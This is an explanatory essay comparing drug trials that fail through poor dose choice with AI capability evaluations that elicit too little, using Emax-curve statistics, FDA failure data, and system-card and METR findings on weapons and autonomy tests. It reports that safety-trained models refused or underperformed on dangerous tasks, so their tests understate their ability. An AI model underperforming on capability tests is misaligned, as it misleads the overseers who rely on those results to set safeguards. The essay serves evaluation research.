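# Phase III drug failures caused by poor dose finding, compared with AI capability tests that elicit too little

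## How drug trials and AI capability tests produce negative results

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that measures whether a drug helps and what harm it does. In an AI capability test, evaluators give a model tasks and record which ones it completes. A negative result in either means only that the test did not show the effect or capability in question. A working drug can fail a trial at the wrong dose, and a model can fail a task that it would have completed with more computation or better tools. Drug developers have dealt with this problem for decades, and some drugs that failed went back into trials and then worked. AI evaluators have only a few years of experience with it, but companies and governments already use their negative results to make decisions about dangerous models.

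### When developers fix the dose

A drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it may go on sale. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the usual size and length of each phase. In Phase 1, researchers spend several months testing the drug in 20 to 100 people to learn how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred that enter Phase 1 get through all three.

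Developers choose the dose in Phase 2. The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes that phase as a search for effectiveness over a range of doses, often using laboratory measurements as substitutes for how patients feel or how long they live. Developers commonly split the phase in two. According to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, a smaller first stage looks for a measurable biological effect, and Phase 2b is the definitive dose-finding trial. The developer writes the chosen dose into the Phase 3 protocol, the study plan that also sets who may take part, how long the trial lasts and what it measures. The FDA offers advice on the design at this point, but the developer doesn't have to follow it. The Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* says one purpose of Phase 3 is to confirm the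 most effective dosage regimen, which includes the dose, schedule, duration and route.

Changing the dose after that is slow and expensive. A Phase 3 trial tests only the dose in its protocol, so a developer who comes to doubt that dose needs a new protocol, new patients and perhaps another Phase 2 trial first. The FDA also wants adequate data from two large controlled trials before it accepts an application. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an undated post by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, puts a typical Phase 3 trial at about $20 million and 3.8 years, with wide variation. Two replacement trials would cost around $40 million and take nearly four years, even if run at the same time. A company may well drop the drug because of that cost and delay, and then nobody finds out whether another dose would have worked.

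A failed Phase 3 trial can leave the cause of failure unclear, as happened with Roche's schizophrenia drug bitopertin. The FDA reports that in an eight-week Phase 2 trial with more than 320 patients, the drug reduced negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal and lack of motivation, by 25% compared with placebo. Three Phase 3 trials then followed more than 1,800 patients for a year or longer, and two of them found no significant improvement. The early result may have been luck, the benefit may fade within a year, the dose may have been wrong for the larger group, or the patients may have differed. Bitopertin is one of 22 drugs, vaccines and devices in the FDA's collection whose promising Phase 2 results did not hold up. Of these, 21 failed at least partly for lack of effectiveness. The agency states that it did not try to establish why the Phase 2 results did not hold up.

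### What an AI capability test consists of

Evaluators testing an AI model choose the tasks, write the instructions, and decide which tools and how much computation the model may use. Where the capability is dangerous, they also bring in human experts. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. Experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Automated tests included an RNA design task that 57 skilled people had also attempted.

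No expert rated the model equal to a world-leading specialist, but two chemistry experts found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it a 0. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept its expanded biological safeguards.

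How far to trust a negative result from a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts. They can give it a command line or internet access, let it produce many answers and keep the best one, or have several copies of it criticise each other's work. They can also place it inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have, so a test that leaves them out could greatly understate what a model can do.

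A model with safety training may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, in which case its score understates its ability. Anthropic therefore ran part of its weapons testing on an earlier version of the model without that training, but even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Despite these difficulties, negative results matter in AI policy, because a company that looks for a dangerous capability and does not find it has grounds to release the model with lighter safeguards. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers this kind of testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one appendix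 as requiring companies that sign to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the means of people who might misuse the model. The appendix's examples include more computation, better scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of material).

Probably no one can currently meet that standard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to state their assumption that elicitation was adequate and defend it, and they think that many of the assumptions behind today's tests cannot yet be well justified. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

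A negative result can also depend on an earlier one. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 finding, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model below CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. If the finding for Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one for Opus 5.5 probably is too.

### False-negative rate and false-negative share

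A negative result is a false negative if the effect or capability is present under conditions that matter. A drug that works only at a poisonous dose, for example, has no useful effect for a trial to miss. Similarly, a capability that appears only after a billion dollars of computation may be irrelevant to a test of what amateurs could do with an AI system, but highly relevant to a test of what governments could do.

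Two measures of error are easy to confuse. The invented figures below describe 100 candidates (drugs or models), 40 of which have the effect or capability being tested for.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Absent | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The false-negative rate is the fraction of real effects that the test misses, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false-negative share is the fraction of negative results that are false, here 10 of 67, or about 15%. Trial designers use the rate because one minus the rate is the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. A regulator needs the share to judge how likely a negative result is to be false.

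The share depends on how common the effect was to begin with. Write π for the fraction of candidates that have it, β for the false-negative rate and α for the fraction of candidates without it that nevertheless test positive. Then

share = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)].

The share of negative results that are false depends on π, the proportion of candidates that have the effect. With β at 25% and α at 5%, as in the table, that share is 6% if 20 of the 100 candidates have the effect and 51% if 80 do. Working drugs may not be as common among drug candidates as capable models are among the models tested, so a false-negative share from drug trials can't be assumed to hold for AI tests, even if the two kinds of test were equally good.

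### The comparison and its status

The comparison has three parts. Dose corresponds to computation, which evaluators usually limit through a token budget, a cap on how much text the model can read and write in one attempt. Regimen corresponds to the scaffold and test protocol, that is, the tools, the number of attempts and the order of work. Patient population corresponds to the choice of model and tasks. A trial can enrol patients whose disease the drug could never have helped, and an evaluator can pick a version of the model that refuses, or tasks that do not require the ability being tested. This third pairing is the loosest because the model is also what is being tested, so it corresponds to the drug too.

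Direct evidence supports the first pairing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on computation changes the measured capability. In tests of hacking skill, AISI found that recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

This is still an argument by analogy, and nothing in pharmacology bears on how a language model uses computation. In both fields, someone fixes a setting in advance, the outcome depends on it, and a bad setting looks much like a missing effect. This similarity is a stronger reason to borrow pharmacology's questions than to borrow its numbers.

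Others have compared the two industries, but no published work appears to compare dose with computation. The physician's post, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, comes closest. It matches the stages of AI development to those of drug development and points out that when one team fails to elicit a dangerous capability, an equally able team might still succeed, if only by chance. It proposes testing on the scale of a Phase 3 trial, with about 3,000 independent attempts, at perhaps $1 million each, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one well-funded group in 1,000 would succeed.

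Rerunning an automated AI test with a larger token budget takes computing time and money, but it doesn't require four years of recruiting patients, as a drug trial can. AI tests with human participants are harder to repeat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks in molecular biology, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. The AI group did not do significantly better across the three core tasks combined, although the models showed signs of helping with individual steps. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so the result was already dated when it was published. Repeating the trial with newer models or better-trained novices would mean recruiting a new group of participants.

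False negatives also have different consequences in the two fields. A false negative in a drug trial leaves patients without a treatment, while one in a dangerous-capability test may lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards.

### An inadequate test and a missed effect

People who criticise a negative result often conflate two claims. The first is that the test was inadequate, meaning it might well have missed a real effect. The second is that an adequate test would have been positive. Readers can often check the first claim from the protocol, but the second is about the drug or model itself and needs separate evidence.

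Suppose a company tests 100 drugs at doses too low for any of them to show a benefit. If 40 of the drugs would work at a proper dose, 40 of the negative results are false and 60 are correct by accident. If only 10 would work, 90 are correct by accident. All 100 trials are inadequate in both cases, so we can't use their inadequacy to work out how many of the drugs would work. When we find a flaw in a test, we return to roughly what we believed before it, which for most experimental drugs was that they would probably fail. The number of badly dosed trials is therefore an upper limit on the number of effects missed through bad dosing, and the true number may be far lower.

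A test can be inadequate because it makes too few attempts or because each attempt is too weak, and statistical methods handle the first problem much better than the second. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use hypothesis tests to determine whether the number of successes in n independent trials is low enough to conclude that the true success rate is below a stated threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and no trial succeeds, n must be about 3,000, because a model that succeeds at exactly the threshold rate has a 5% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims attached to them.

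Smaller samples provide surprisingly little evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers 520 attempts to provoke harmful output from a model that produces it either once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. A clean record multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who began at 50% should move to 44%. A single harmful output would have moved the same person to 61%. At rates above roughly 1.3 in 1,000, however, a clean record is more informative than a single harmful output.

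Running more attempts does not help if each attempt is too weak. Three thousand attempts at a tenth of the necessary token budget give a very precise estimate of how the model performs at that budget, just as a huge trial of an ineffective dose gives a precise estimate of no effect.

In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR kept the two claims separate. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper bound on the model's abilities, but reported that it would have needed more hard tasks to find one. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend across earlier models, some information from Anthropic and poor choices it had seen the model make in open-ended work. In November, METR (2026) reported that it was uncertain about the successor, Mythos 5.2, but thought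 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

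## How a wrong dose makes a working drug fail

A drug's effect depends on the dose, and a trial is more likely to detect a larger effect. A drug that works can therefore fail a large, well-run trial because the developer chose too low a dose. Too high a dose can also end a drug's development, since side effects may cause patients to leave the trial or outweigh the benefit. Developers usually make these mistakes in Phase 2, and many of the reasons are commercial.

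### The dose-response curve

Pharmacologists often describe the relation between dose and effect with the Emax model:

E(D) = Emax · D^h / (ED50^h + D^h).

D is the dose, and E(D) is the average benefit over placebo at that dose. Emax is the largest benefit the drug can produce at any dose. ED50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. The exponent h, called the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the benefit rises around ED50. Well above ED50, the curve flattens, and raising the dose adds almost no benefit.

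*Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model* traces the formula to Archibald Hill's work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin. The European Medicines Agency's *Report from Dose Finding Workshop* (2015) describes two meta-analyses of drug trials that compared several doses. A simple version of the formula fitted most of the results, and the version with an adjustable h fitted all but one.

Suppose a hypothetical drug has an Emax of 10 points on a symptom scale, an ED50 of 50 mg and an h of 1. At 25 mg the benefit is 10 × 25 / (50 + 25), or 3.3 points. At 100 mg it is 6.7 points. The developer runs a Phase 3 trial with 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(20²/200 + 20²/200), or 2 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the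 observed difference must be at least 1.96 × 2, or 3.9 points. The true benefit at 25 mg is smaller than that, so a trial at that dose succeeds only if the observed difference exceeds the true benefit by chance.

| Dose | True benefit | Chance that one trial succeeds | Chance that two trials both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg | 3.3 points | 38.5% | 15% |
| 50 mg | 5.0 points | 70.5% | 50% |
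| 100 mg | 6.7 points | 91.5% | 84% |
| 200 mg | 8.0 points | 97.9% | 96% |
| 400 mg | 8.9 points | 99.4% | 99% |

If a regulator requires two successful trials, this drug has a 15% chance of succeeding in both at 25 mg and an 84% chance at 100 mg. At 25 mg, both trials fail 38% of the time. The second failure then looks like independent confirmation of the first, although both trials used the same dose, which was too low.

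A bigger trial can make up for a low dose only if the dose still gives enough benefit to detect. Detecting half the benefit takes four times as many patients, so the developer would need 800 patients per group at 25 mg to match the power of the 100 mg trial. If the curve is steeper, with an h of 3, the benefit at 25 mg is just 1.1 points, and a trial with 200 patients per group has about an 8% chance of success. Matching the power of the original 100 mg trial would take 7,200 patients per group.

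The schedule can cause the same problem. If the body removes half of a drug every six hours and patients take it once a day, the level in the blood falls to about a sixteenth of its peak before the next dose. A drug that needs a steady level might work for only part of the day, and the same daily amount split into smaller doses might work better. *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), usually called E4, is the basic international guideline on the subject. It was issued by ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. E4 suggests comparing such schedules and says patients should stay on each dose long enough for the full effect to appear.

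### When the dose is too high

In the example, going from 100 mg to 400 mg adds only 2.2 points of benefit, while side effects may keep rising. Suppose half the patients on 400 mg stop taking the drug and lose its benefit, but are still counted in the trial's average. The average benefit drops from 8.9 to 4.4 points and, with the same standard error, the chance of success drops to 60%. If only a tenth of patients stop at 100 mg, the average benefit is 6.0 points and the chance of success is 85%, so the trial is more likely to succeed with the smaller dose even though the larger one works better for patients who keep taking it.

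Some drugs also work less well at high doses even in patients who tolerate them. ICH gives the example of drugs that partly activate and partly block their target, whose effect can rise and then fall as the dose increases. The Emax formula can't describe this pattern, and a developer who tests only high doses may miss the benefit.

Cancer medicine has the best-documented cases of excessive doses. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* (Zettler, 2024) reviews several. In the Phase 3 trial of regorafenib, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, 67% of patients taking it had side effects that led doctors to change or interrupt the dose, against 23% on placebo. A later trial randomly assigned 123 patients to the standard 160 mg or to 80 mg rising to 160 mg over three weeks. More of the patients who started at 80 mg went on to a third cycle of treatment, and the time before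 the cancer progressed was similar in both groups.

With niraparib, for ovarian cancer, 69% of patients had to drop from 300 mg to 200 mg, and about half of those dropped again to 100 mg. The company later found that the drug held the cancer back for about as long at the reduced doses as at 300 mg. Patients weren't assigned to these doses at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence. Those who needed a cut may have had unusually high blood levels of the drug, in which case a smaller dose could have given them as much as other patients got from 300 mg.

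The FDA approved both drugs anyway, so these cases show that a high dose can make treatment harder to bear, but not that it can make a working drug fail. The evidence for that is weaker. The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* reports one possible case, the PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that companies had tested largely at the highest dose patients could tolerate. In the trials meant to support approval, patients who received these drugs appeared to die sooner than patients in the comparison groups, and the dose may have contributed.

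Eighteen drugs that inhibit Hsp90, a protein that many cancer cells depend on, had entered human trials by 2014, but by 2021 the FDA had approved none of them. Bridges, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside*, argue that developers tested these drugs at close to the maximum tolerated dose, mostly expecting them to work alone, when they might have worked at low doses alongside radiation. Their main evidence comes from cells and mice. In two of three mouse tumours, a low dose of one such drug and radiation each did little alone but together halted growth. This is a good reason to try the combination in patients, but it is not much evidence that the earlier trials missed a drug that works, since many treatments that shrink tumours in mice fail in people.

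### Why developers choose the wrong dose

Developers have set doses both too high and too low, sometimes within one class of drugs. EMA notes that doctors later reduced the dose of the antipsychotic risperidone from 16 mg to 2 to 4 mg, but raised that of olanzapine, another antipsychotic, from 10 mg to more than 30 mg. These errors came to light through years of use after the drugs reached the market, which a drug that fails in Phase 3 doesn't get.

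The most basic problem is that companies test too few doses, too close together. *Dose Finding in the Clinical Development* (Lyauk, Jonker and Lund, 2019) examined the FDA's files on 60 development programmes that ended in approval between February 2015 and February 2017, and found 46 early trials designed to compare doses. Of these, 52% tested two or three doses, with the highest no more than five times the lowest. Only 20% tested at least four doses over a tenfold range or wider, which is the minimum that regulators and companies had recommended at the EMA meeting.

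Testing a narrow range of doses can hide the curve completely. If the invented drug's developer tests 200, 300 and 400 mg, the true benefits are 8.0, 8.6 and 8.9 points, and all three doses look the same. If the developer tests 5, 10 and 15 mg, none gives more than 2.3 points and the drug looks useless. Lyauk and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real programmes. Those whose early trials showed a relation between dose and benefit had typically tested four doses over a 15-fold range, while those whose trials showed none had typically tested three over a fourfold range. However, only 18 programmes reported such an analysis, and a relation is easier to show for a drug whose effect really varies with dose.

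Phase 2 trials are also small. Suppose the developer of the invented drug puts 50 patients in each group. The standard error of each comparison doubles to 4 points, and even 100 mg has only a 38.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit over placebo. The true difference between 50 mg and 100 mg is 1.7 points, so the less effective dose comes out ahead about a third of the time. To detect that difference with 90% power, the developer would need roughly 3,000 patients per group, as many as a large Phase 3 trial enrols in total.

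Developers make this worse by comparing each dose separately with placebo and carrying forward a dose that reaches statistical significance. This treats the result at 50 mg as if it were no evidence about the effect of 100 mg. In *The Future Place Of Modeling In Drug Development*, Lewis Sheiner, a pharmacologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described the alternative, which is to assume that "a smooth asymptotic functional relationship exists" between exposure to a drug and its effect. The developer can then fit one curve to the data from every group and estimate the benefit even at doses that no patient took.

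According to the EMA, pairwise testing was still the most common approach in Phase 2 when the workshop met, although neither European nor American regulators required it. It is simple to plan and explain, and companies hope that a successful Phase 2 trial of this kind will count as one of the large trials needed for approval. That hope discourages them from adding doses, because each extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive, and the statistical correction for this makes every comparison harder to pass.

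The outcome that matters may also be too rare or too slow for Phase 2 to measure. In trials of drugs that prevent blood clots, only 2 or 3% of patients have a stroke or similar event, so very few events occur in a trial of a few hundred people. Developers have instead chosen doses by looking at bleeding, which is more common. Bleeding shows when a dose is too high but is little help in judging whether a lower one still prevents strokes. The resulting choice is "an informed guess", according to the workshop's report. Some substitute measures are much better. In HIV and hepatitis C, the amount of virus in the blood responds quickly and tracks the disease closely, and developers have used it successfully to choose doses.

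Dose finding for cancer drugs follows a separate tradition, which FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces to chemotherapy. The older drugs killed dividing cells of every kind. A higher dose killed more of the tumour but also did more harm, which patients with no alternative accepted. Developers therefore looked for the maximum tolerated dose and used it, or a dose near it, in later trials. Newer drugs act on particular molecules, and once a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose may add only side effects. Many developers still kept the old method. Zettler cites an analysis of 116 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and August 2021, in which the recommended dose was the maximum tolerated dose for nearly 40% of the drugs.

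The usual way to find that dose, the 3+3 design, is crude. Researchers give three patients a dose, and if none has a severe reaction they give the next three a higher one. If one patient reacts, they treat three more at the same dose, and if two react they conclude that the dose is too high. Six patients are so few that even if a quarter of all patients would react severely, there is an 18% chance that none of the six will. Researchers also typically watch for reactions for only a few weeks, while patients may take a modern cancer drug for years. In the 3+3 trial of cabozantinib, none of six patients on the highest dose had a severe reaction in the first 28 days, but 23 of the trial's 35 patients eventually needed a lower dose, as did 79% of patients in Phase 3.

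Companies make most of these choices because they want to reach the market quickly. Bridges and colleagues explain the reasoning for cancer drugs. The cost of making the drug hardly matters, so a company saves little by finding a lower dose. A trial of low doses has to be larger and longer, which delays approval and may lose the company the advantage of being first. The trial might also reveal new problems. Regulators have had limited power to push back. In Europe they cannot refuse a drug solely because the company chose its dose poorly, and for years people in the industry called dose selection "the sponsor's risk", meaning the risk of the company that runs the trial.

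The invented developer above could have raised its chances from 15% to 84% by choosing a better dose, but a real developer in Phase 2 doesn't know where its drug lies on the curve, or whether it works at all. Most drugs at that stage probably don't work, so a thorough search for the best dose is usually money spent on a drug that will fail anyway. Lyauk and colleagues suggested in 2019 that companies were also learning from a biased record. The FDA published its files on approved drugs but at that time kept its reasons for refusals confidential, so a developer could see which shortcuts had not prevented approval, but had a harder time finding out which ones had led to refusal. The agency began publishing its refusal letters in 2025.

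Dose finding can also be difficult because patients may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a dose that probably won't help, and ethics boards may refuse to allow it. A patient with a serious infection or a curable cancer who receives too little at first may lose the only chance of a cure.

### Learning and confirming

In 1997 Sheiner distinguished between trials for learning and trials for confirming, a distinction that people in drug development still use. A learning trial measures how the effect changes with dose, time and type of patient, and it works best with many doses over a wide range. Testing whether one chosen treatment beats its comparison is the job of a confirming trial, which works best with one dose and many patients.

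Lyauk and colleagues describe how Sheiner arranged learning and confirming into two cycles. In the first, researchers learn what dose healthy volunteers tolerate, then confirm in a small group of patients that this dose shows some sign of working. In the second, they test many doses in patients to learn which one best balances benefit and harm, then confirm that choice in Phase 3. Sheiner thought companies concentrated on confirming, because that wins approval, and neglected learning.

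The 60 programmes partly support his view. Among the 56 whose path Lyauk and colleagues could trace, 43% went straight from the first trial in patients to confirmatory trials and so skipped most of the second cycle, though many of those first trials included several doses. About half of the programmes also tested more than one dose in their confirmatory trials. Lyauk and colleagues take this as a sign that developers were still learning at a stage meant for confirming. Testing more than one dose can also be a sensible hedge, and they cite simulations in which carrying two doses into Phase 3 gave a better chance of success than carrying one.

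All 60 programmes ended in approval, so they show that a drug can be approved despite poor dose finding, but not how often drugs fail because of it. Estimating that would require studying the failures. Good learning before Phase 3 doesn't guarantee success either, since some of the 22 drugs and other products in the FDA's collection of disappointing Phase 3 results had already been through fairly large Phase 2 trials.

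### Remedies and their limits

Regulators have recommended better dose finding for more than 30 years. ICH's 1994 guideline recommends trials that randomly assign patients to several fixed doses, over as wide a range as is practical and safe. It suggests that doing this early may reduce the number of failed Phase 3 trials. The EMA meeting concluded two decades later that the guideline had not had the desired effect, probably because it was too vague about what companies should do. By the end of July, ICH had agreed to revise the guideline but had not reached the drafting stage, according to a status table from Japan's drug regulator, PMDA (2026).

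The EMA meeting recommended testing four to seven doses, with the highest more than ten times the lowest, for example from a tenth of the maximum tolerated dose up to the maximum. For the invented drug, doses of 20, 50, 100 and 250 mg would give true benefits of 2.9, 5.0, 6.7 and 8.3 points, enough to show both the rise of the curve and the start of its plateau.

Developers can analyse such a trial with MCP-Mod (multiple comparisons and modelling), which the EMA has formally endorsed for Phase 2. Before the trial, statisticians list several plausible shapes for the curve, such as a straight line, an early plateau and a late, steep rise. Afterwards, they test for each shape by weighting and combining the group averages, using the weights that would give the strongest signal if that shape were correct. If the largest of these signals passes a threshold adjusted for the number of shapes tested,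 they conclude that the effect varies with dose. They then fit the shapes that passed, pick the best or average them, and estimate the dose that should give the benefit they want. If no shape passes and the doses covered a wide range, the developer has much better reason to blame the drug than one who tested a single dose.

No statistical method can recover what the trial didn't measure. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* reports an Emax curve fitted to data from a placebo group and three doses, the highest 0.1 micrograms per kilogram. The researchers estimated the ED50 fairly well, at 0.064 micrograms per kilogram. But their estimate of the dose giving 95% of the maximum effect was 0.242, more than twice the highest dose tested. Its confidence interval ran from 0.114 to 1.948, so anyone using the trial to choose a dose near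 the plateau would be uncertain by a factor of 17.

Trials can also adjust their doses as results come in. The EMA meeting discussed a trial in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that compared four doses with placebo in 300 to 800 patients and assigned more people to whichever dose was doing best. This requires an outcome that appears quickly, because if the outcome takes a year, recruitment may be over before the first useful results arrive.

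Companies would have more reason to run careful dose-finding trials if these counted towards approval. At the EMA meeting, industry representatives proposed that a well-designed dose-finding trial should be able to replace one of the two large trials, and the agency said its rules already allowed this in some cases. BioCentury's *Scrutinizing dose finding* (2015) reported that companies wanted "more than a hint" before they changed their methods. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) has since clarified how companies should plan, check and document modelling evidence, but it does not require them to test more doses.

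The FDA has gone further in cancer. In 2021 it launched Project Optimus to move developers away from the maximum tolerated dose, and in August 2024 it issued final guidance, which was still current in mid-2026. The FDA recommends that developers randomly assign patients to two or more doses and compare side effects as well as tumour response, preferably before they apply for approval. This recommendation also applies to drugs with fast-track status. The guidance is not binding, and The Cancer Letter reported that the agency had no explicit authority to demand dose-finding studies before a drug reaches the market. But the FDA can halt a proposed trial if the company hasn't justified the dose, and it can require further studies after approval. Zettler cites a count in which 78 of 132 new cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2022 came with a requirement to collect more information on dosing.

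The recommended comparison is fairly small because the FDA does not expect it to prove that one dose is better than another. The small size keeps it affordable but means it can favour the wrong dose. If one dose truly shrinks tumours in 40% of patients and another in 30%, a comparison with 40 patients per dose will show the worse dose matching or beating the better one about 20% of the time. Tumour shrinkage is also a substitute for longer life, so the dose that shrinks tumours in the most patients may not be the one that helps patients most.

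## How many drug failures have been traced to dose or patient selection

Nobody has counted how many drugs failed Phase 3 because of a wrong dose, but several groups have counted the reasons for failure more broadly. The best of these counts has a separate category for dose and found doubts about the dose in 16% of the new drugs that the FDA initially turned down. Most other counts record only that a drug showed too little benefit, which could mean that the drug was useless or that patients received too little of it.

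### Applications that the FDA turned down

In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014) used FDA letters and reviews, including internal ones, to study applications for new molecular entities (active ingredients never before sold in the United States) first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. They excluded biologic drugs, diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before the FDA acted. The FDA approved 151 of the remaining 302 drugs at the first review and turned down the other 151. It later approved 71 of the drugs it had turned down, after a median delay of 435 days.

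The FDA had doubts about the dose in 24 of the 151 unsuccessful applications, or 15.9%. Sacks and colleagues counted a case when the agency could not settle on a dose to put on the label, usually because the company had tested too few doses. In some cases, two studies of the same dose disagreed, or the proposed dose caused side effects and a lower one looked as if it might work. Most of the drugs that the FDA wanted tested at other doses were for long-term conditions such as epilepsy, asthma and pain.

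The companies could not justify the dose of these 24 drugs, but many of the drugs may not be false negatives. A drug can beat placebo at a dose that is higher than it needs to be, and the FDA may then turn it down because a safer dose probably exists, even though the trial detected the benefit.

The figures on patient selection have a similar problem. Eleven applications (7.3%) failed because the people in the trials did not resemble the people likely to take the drug. That leaves open whether the drug would work in ordinary use, but it doesn't mean the trial missed an effect. The 17 applications (11.3%) with inconsistent results may be more relevant. In these, the drug typically seemed to work only in some studies, at some sites or in subgroups the company had not planned to analyse. Some of these drugs may help only certain patients, but others probably looked effective in a subgroup by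 chance. A company that tests a useless drug in ten separate subgroups has a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. One application could have several faults, so adding the 24, 11 and 17 together could count some applications more than once.

The percentage these 24 drugs represent depends on the denominator. They make up 8% of all 302 applications and 16% of those turned down. Excluding the 23 drugs rejected only for manufacturing or labelling problems raises the share to 19% (24 of 128). Sacks and colleagues counted every dose problem as a fault in the evidence for both efficacy and safety, so the 24 drugs also make up 27% of the 89 applications with an efficacy fault.

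Efficacy faults were much more common among the drugs still unapproved by June 2013 (61 of 80, or 76.3%) than among those that won approval late (28 of 71, or 39.4%). Safety faults were about equally common in both groups. One explanation is that most drugs without good evidence of benefit don't have much benefit. Another is that companies can often answer a safety question with more data or a new analysis, but may need another large trial to settle a doubtful benefit, and give up instead. The last applications arrived less than a year before the June 2013 cutoff, so some of the unapproved drugs may have won approval later.

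A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the 302 drugs include only those whose companies thought they had enough evidence to apply for approval. Companies usually don't apply when Phase 3 trials show no benefit, so this record leaves out most of the drugs that failed for that reason.

### Failures in late-stage trials

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) included those drugs. The study covered 640 new drugs, biologics and vaccines that entered Phase 3 or equivalent trials between 1998 and 2008, with follow-up to the end of 2015. By then 344 of them (54%) had failed and 296 had won approval in at least one country. Of the failures, 195 (57%) were for inadequate efficacy, 59 (17%) for safety and 74 (22%) for commercial or other reasons. The researchers could not find a reason for the other 16.

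The study had no category for dose. Efficacy failures included any drug that did not show a statistically significant benefit over the control, so a good drug tested at a tenth of the right dose would count as one of the 195 efficacy failures. A good drug tested at three times the right dose might count as one of the 59 safety failures. We can't tell from the totals how many such drugs there were.

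The reasons came from public and commercial sources such as company filings, press releases and investor calls, where companies choose what to say. Pink Sheet's *Reader, Be Wary* describes an FDA study that found companies rarely disclose the agency's full reasons for rejecting a drug. A company might also say it dropped a drug for commercial reasons when the trial result was weak. The stated reasons are hard to check because journals had published the main trial results for only 138 of the 344 failed drugs (40%), and for only 6 of the 74 that failed for commercial reasons.

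Pooling more studies of this kind doesn't show how many failures were caused by wrong doses. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 17 studies of why drugs failed between 1963 and 2016 and attributed about 77% of failures to biological causes. That category covers efficacy, safety and the way the body absorbs and processes a drug, so it includes failures caused by wrong doses. The researchers, several of whom belong to groups that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, take the 77% as a sign that animal tests predict poorly. But a drug that works in mice and then fails in people because the dose was too low would also be part of the 77%, even though the mouse results were not misleading.

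### Did the drug reach its target?

A 2012 review of Phase 2 decisions on 44 Pfizer programmes found that lack of efficacy caused most of the failures. In 43% of cases, however, the reviewers could not conclude whether the trial had adequately tested the idea that acting on the drug's target molecule would help patients.

They judged this by three criteria they called the three pillars of survival. First, enough of the drug must reach the part of the body where it is supposed to act. Second, it must bind to its target there, which pharmacologists call target engagement. Third, the binding must change what the target does, for example by shutting down an enzyme. Suppose a company tests a drug for depression and patients don't improve. If brain scans show that the drug occupied nearly all of its target, and other measurements show that the target's activity changed, the mechanism probably doesn't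 help depression. If the company never checked whether the drug entered the brain, the same result is much weaker evidence against the mechanism.

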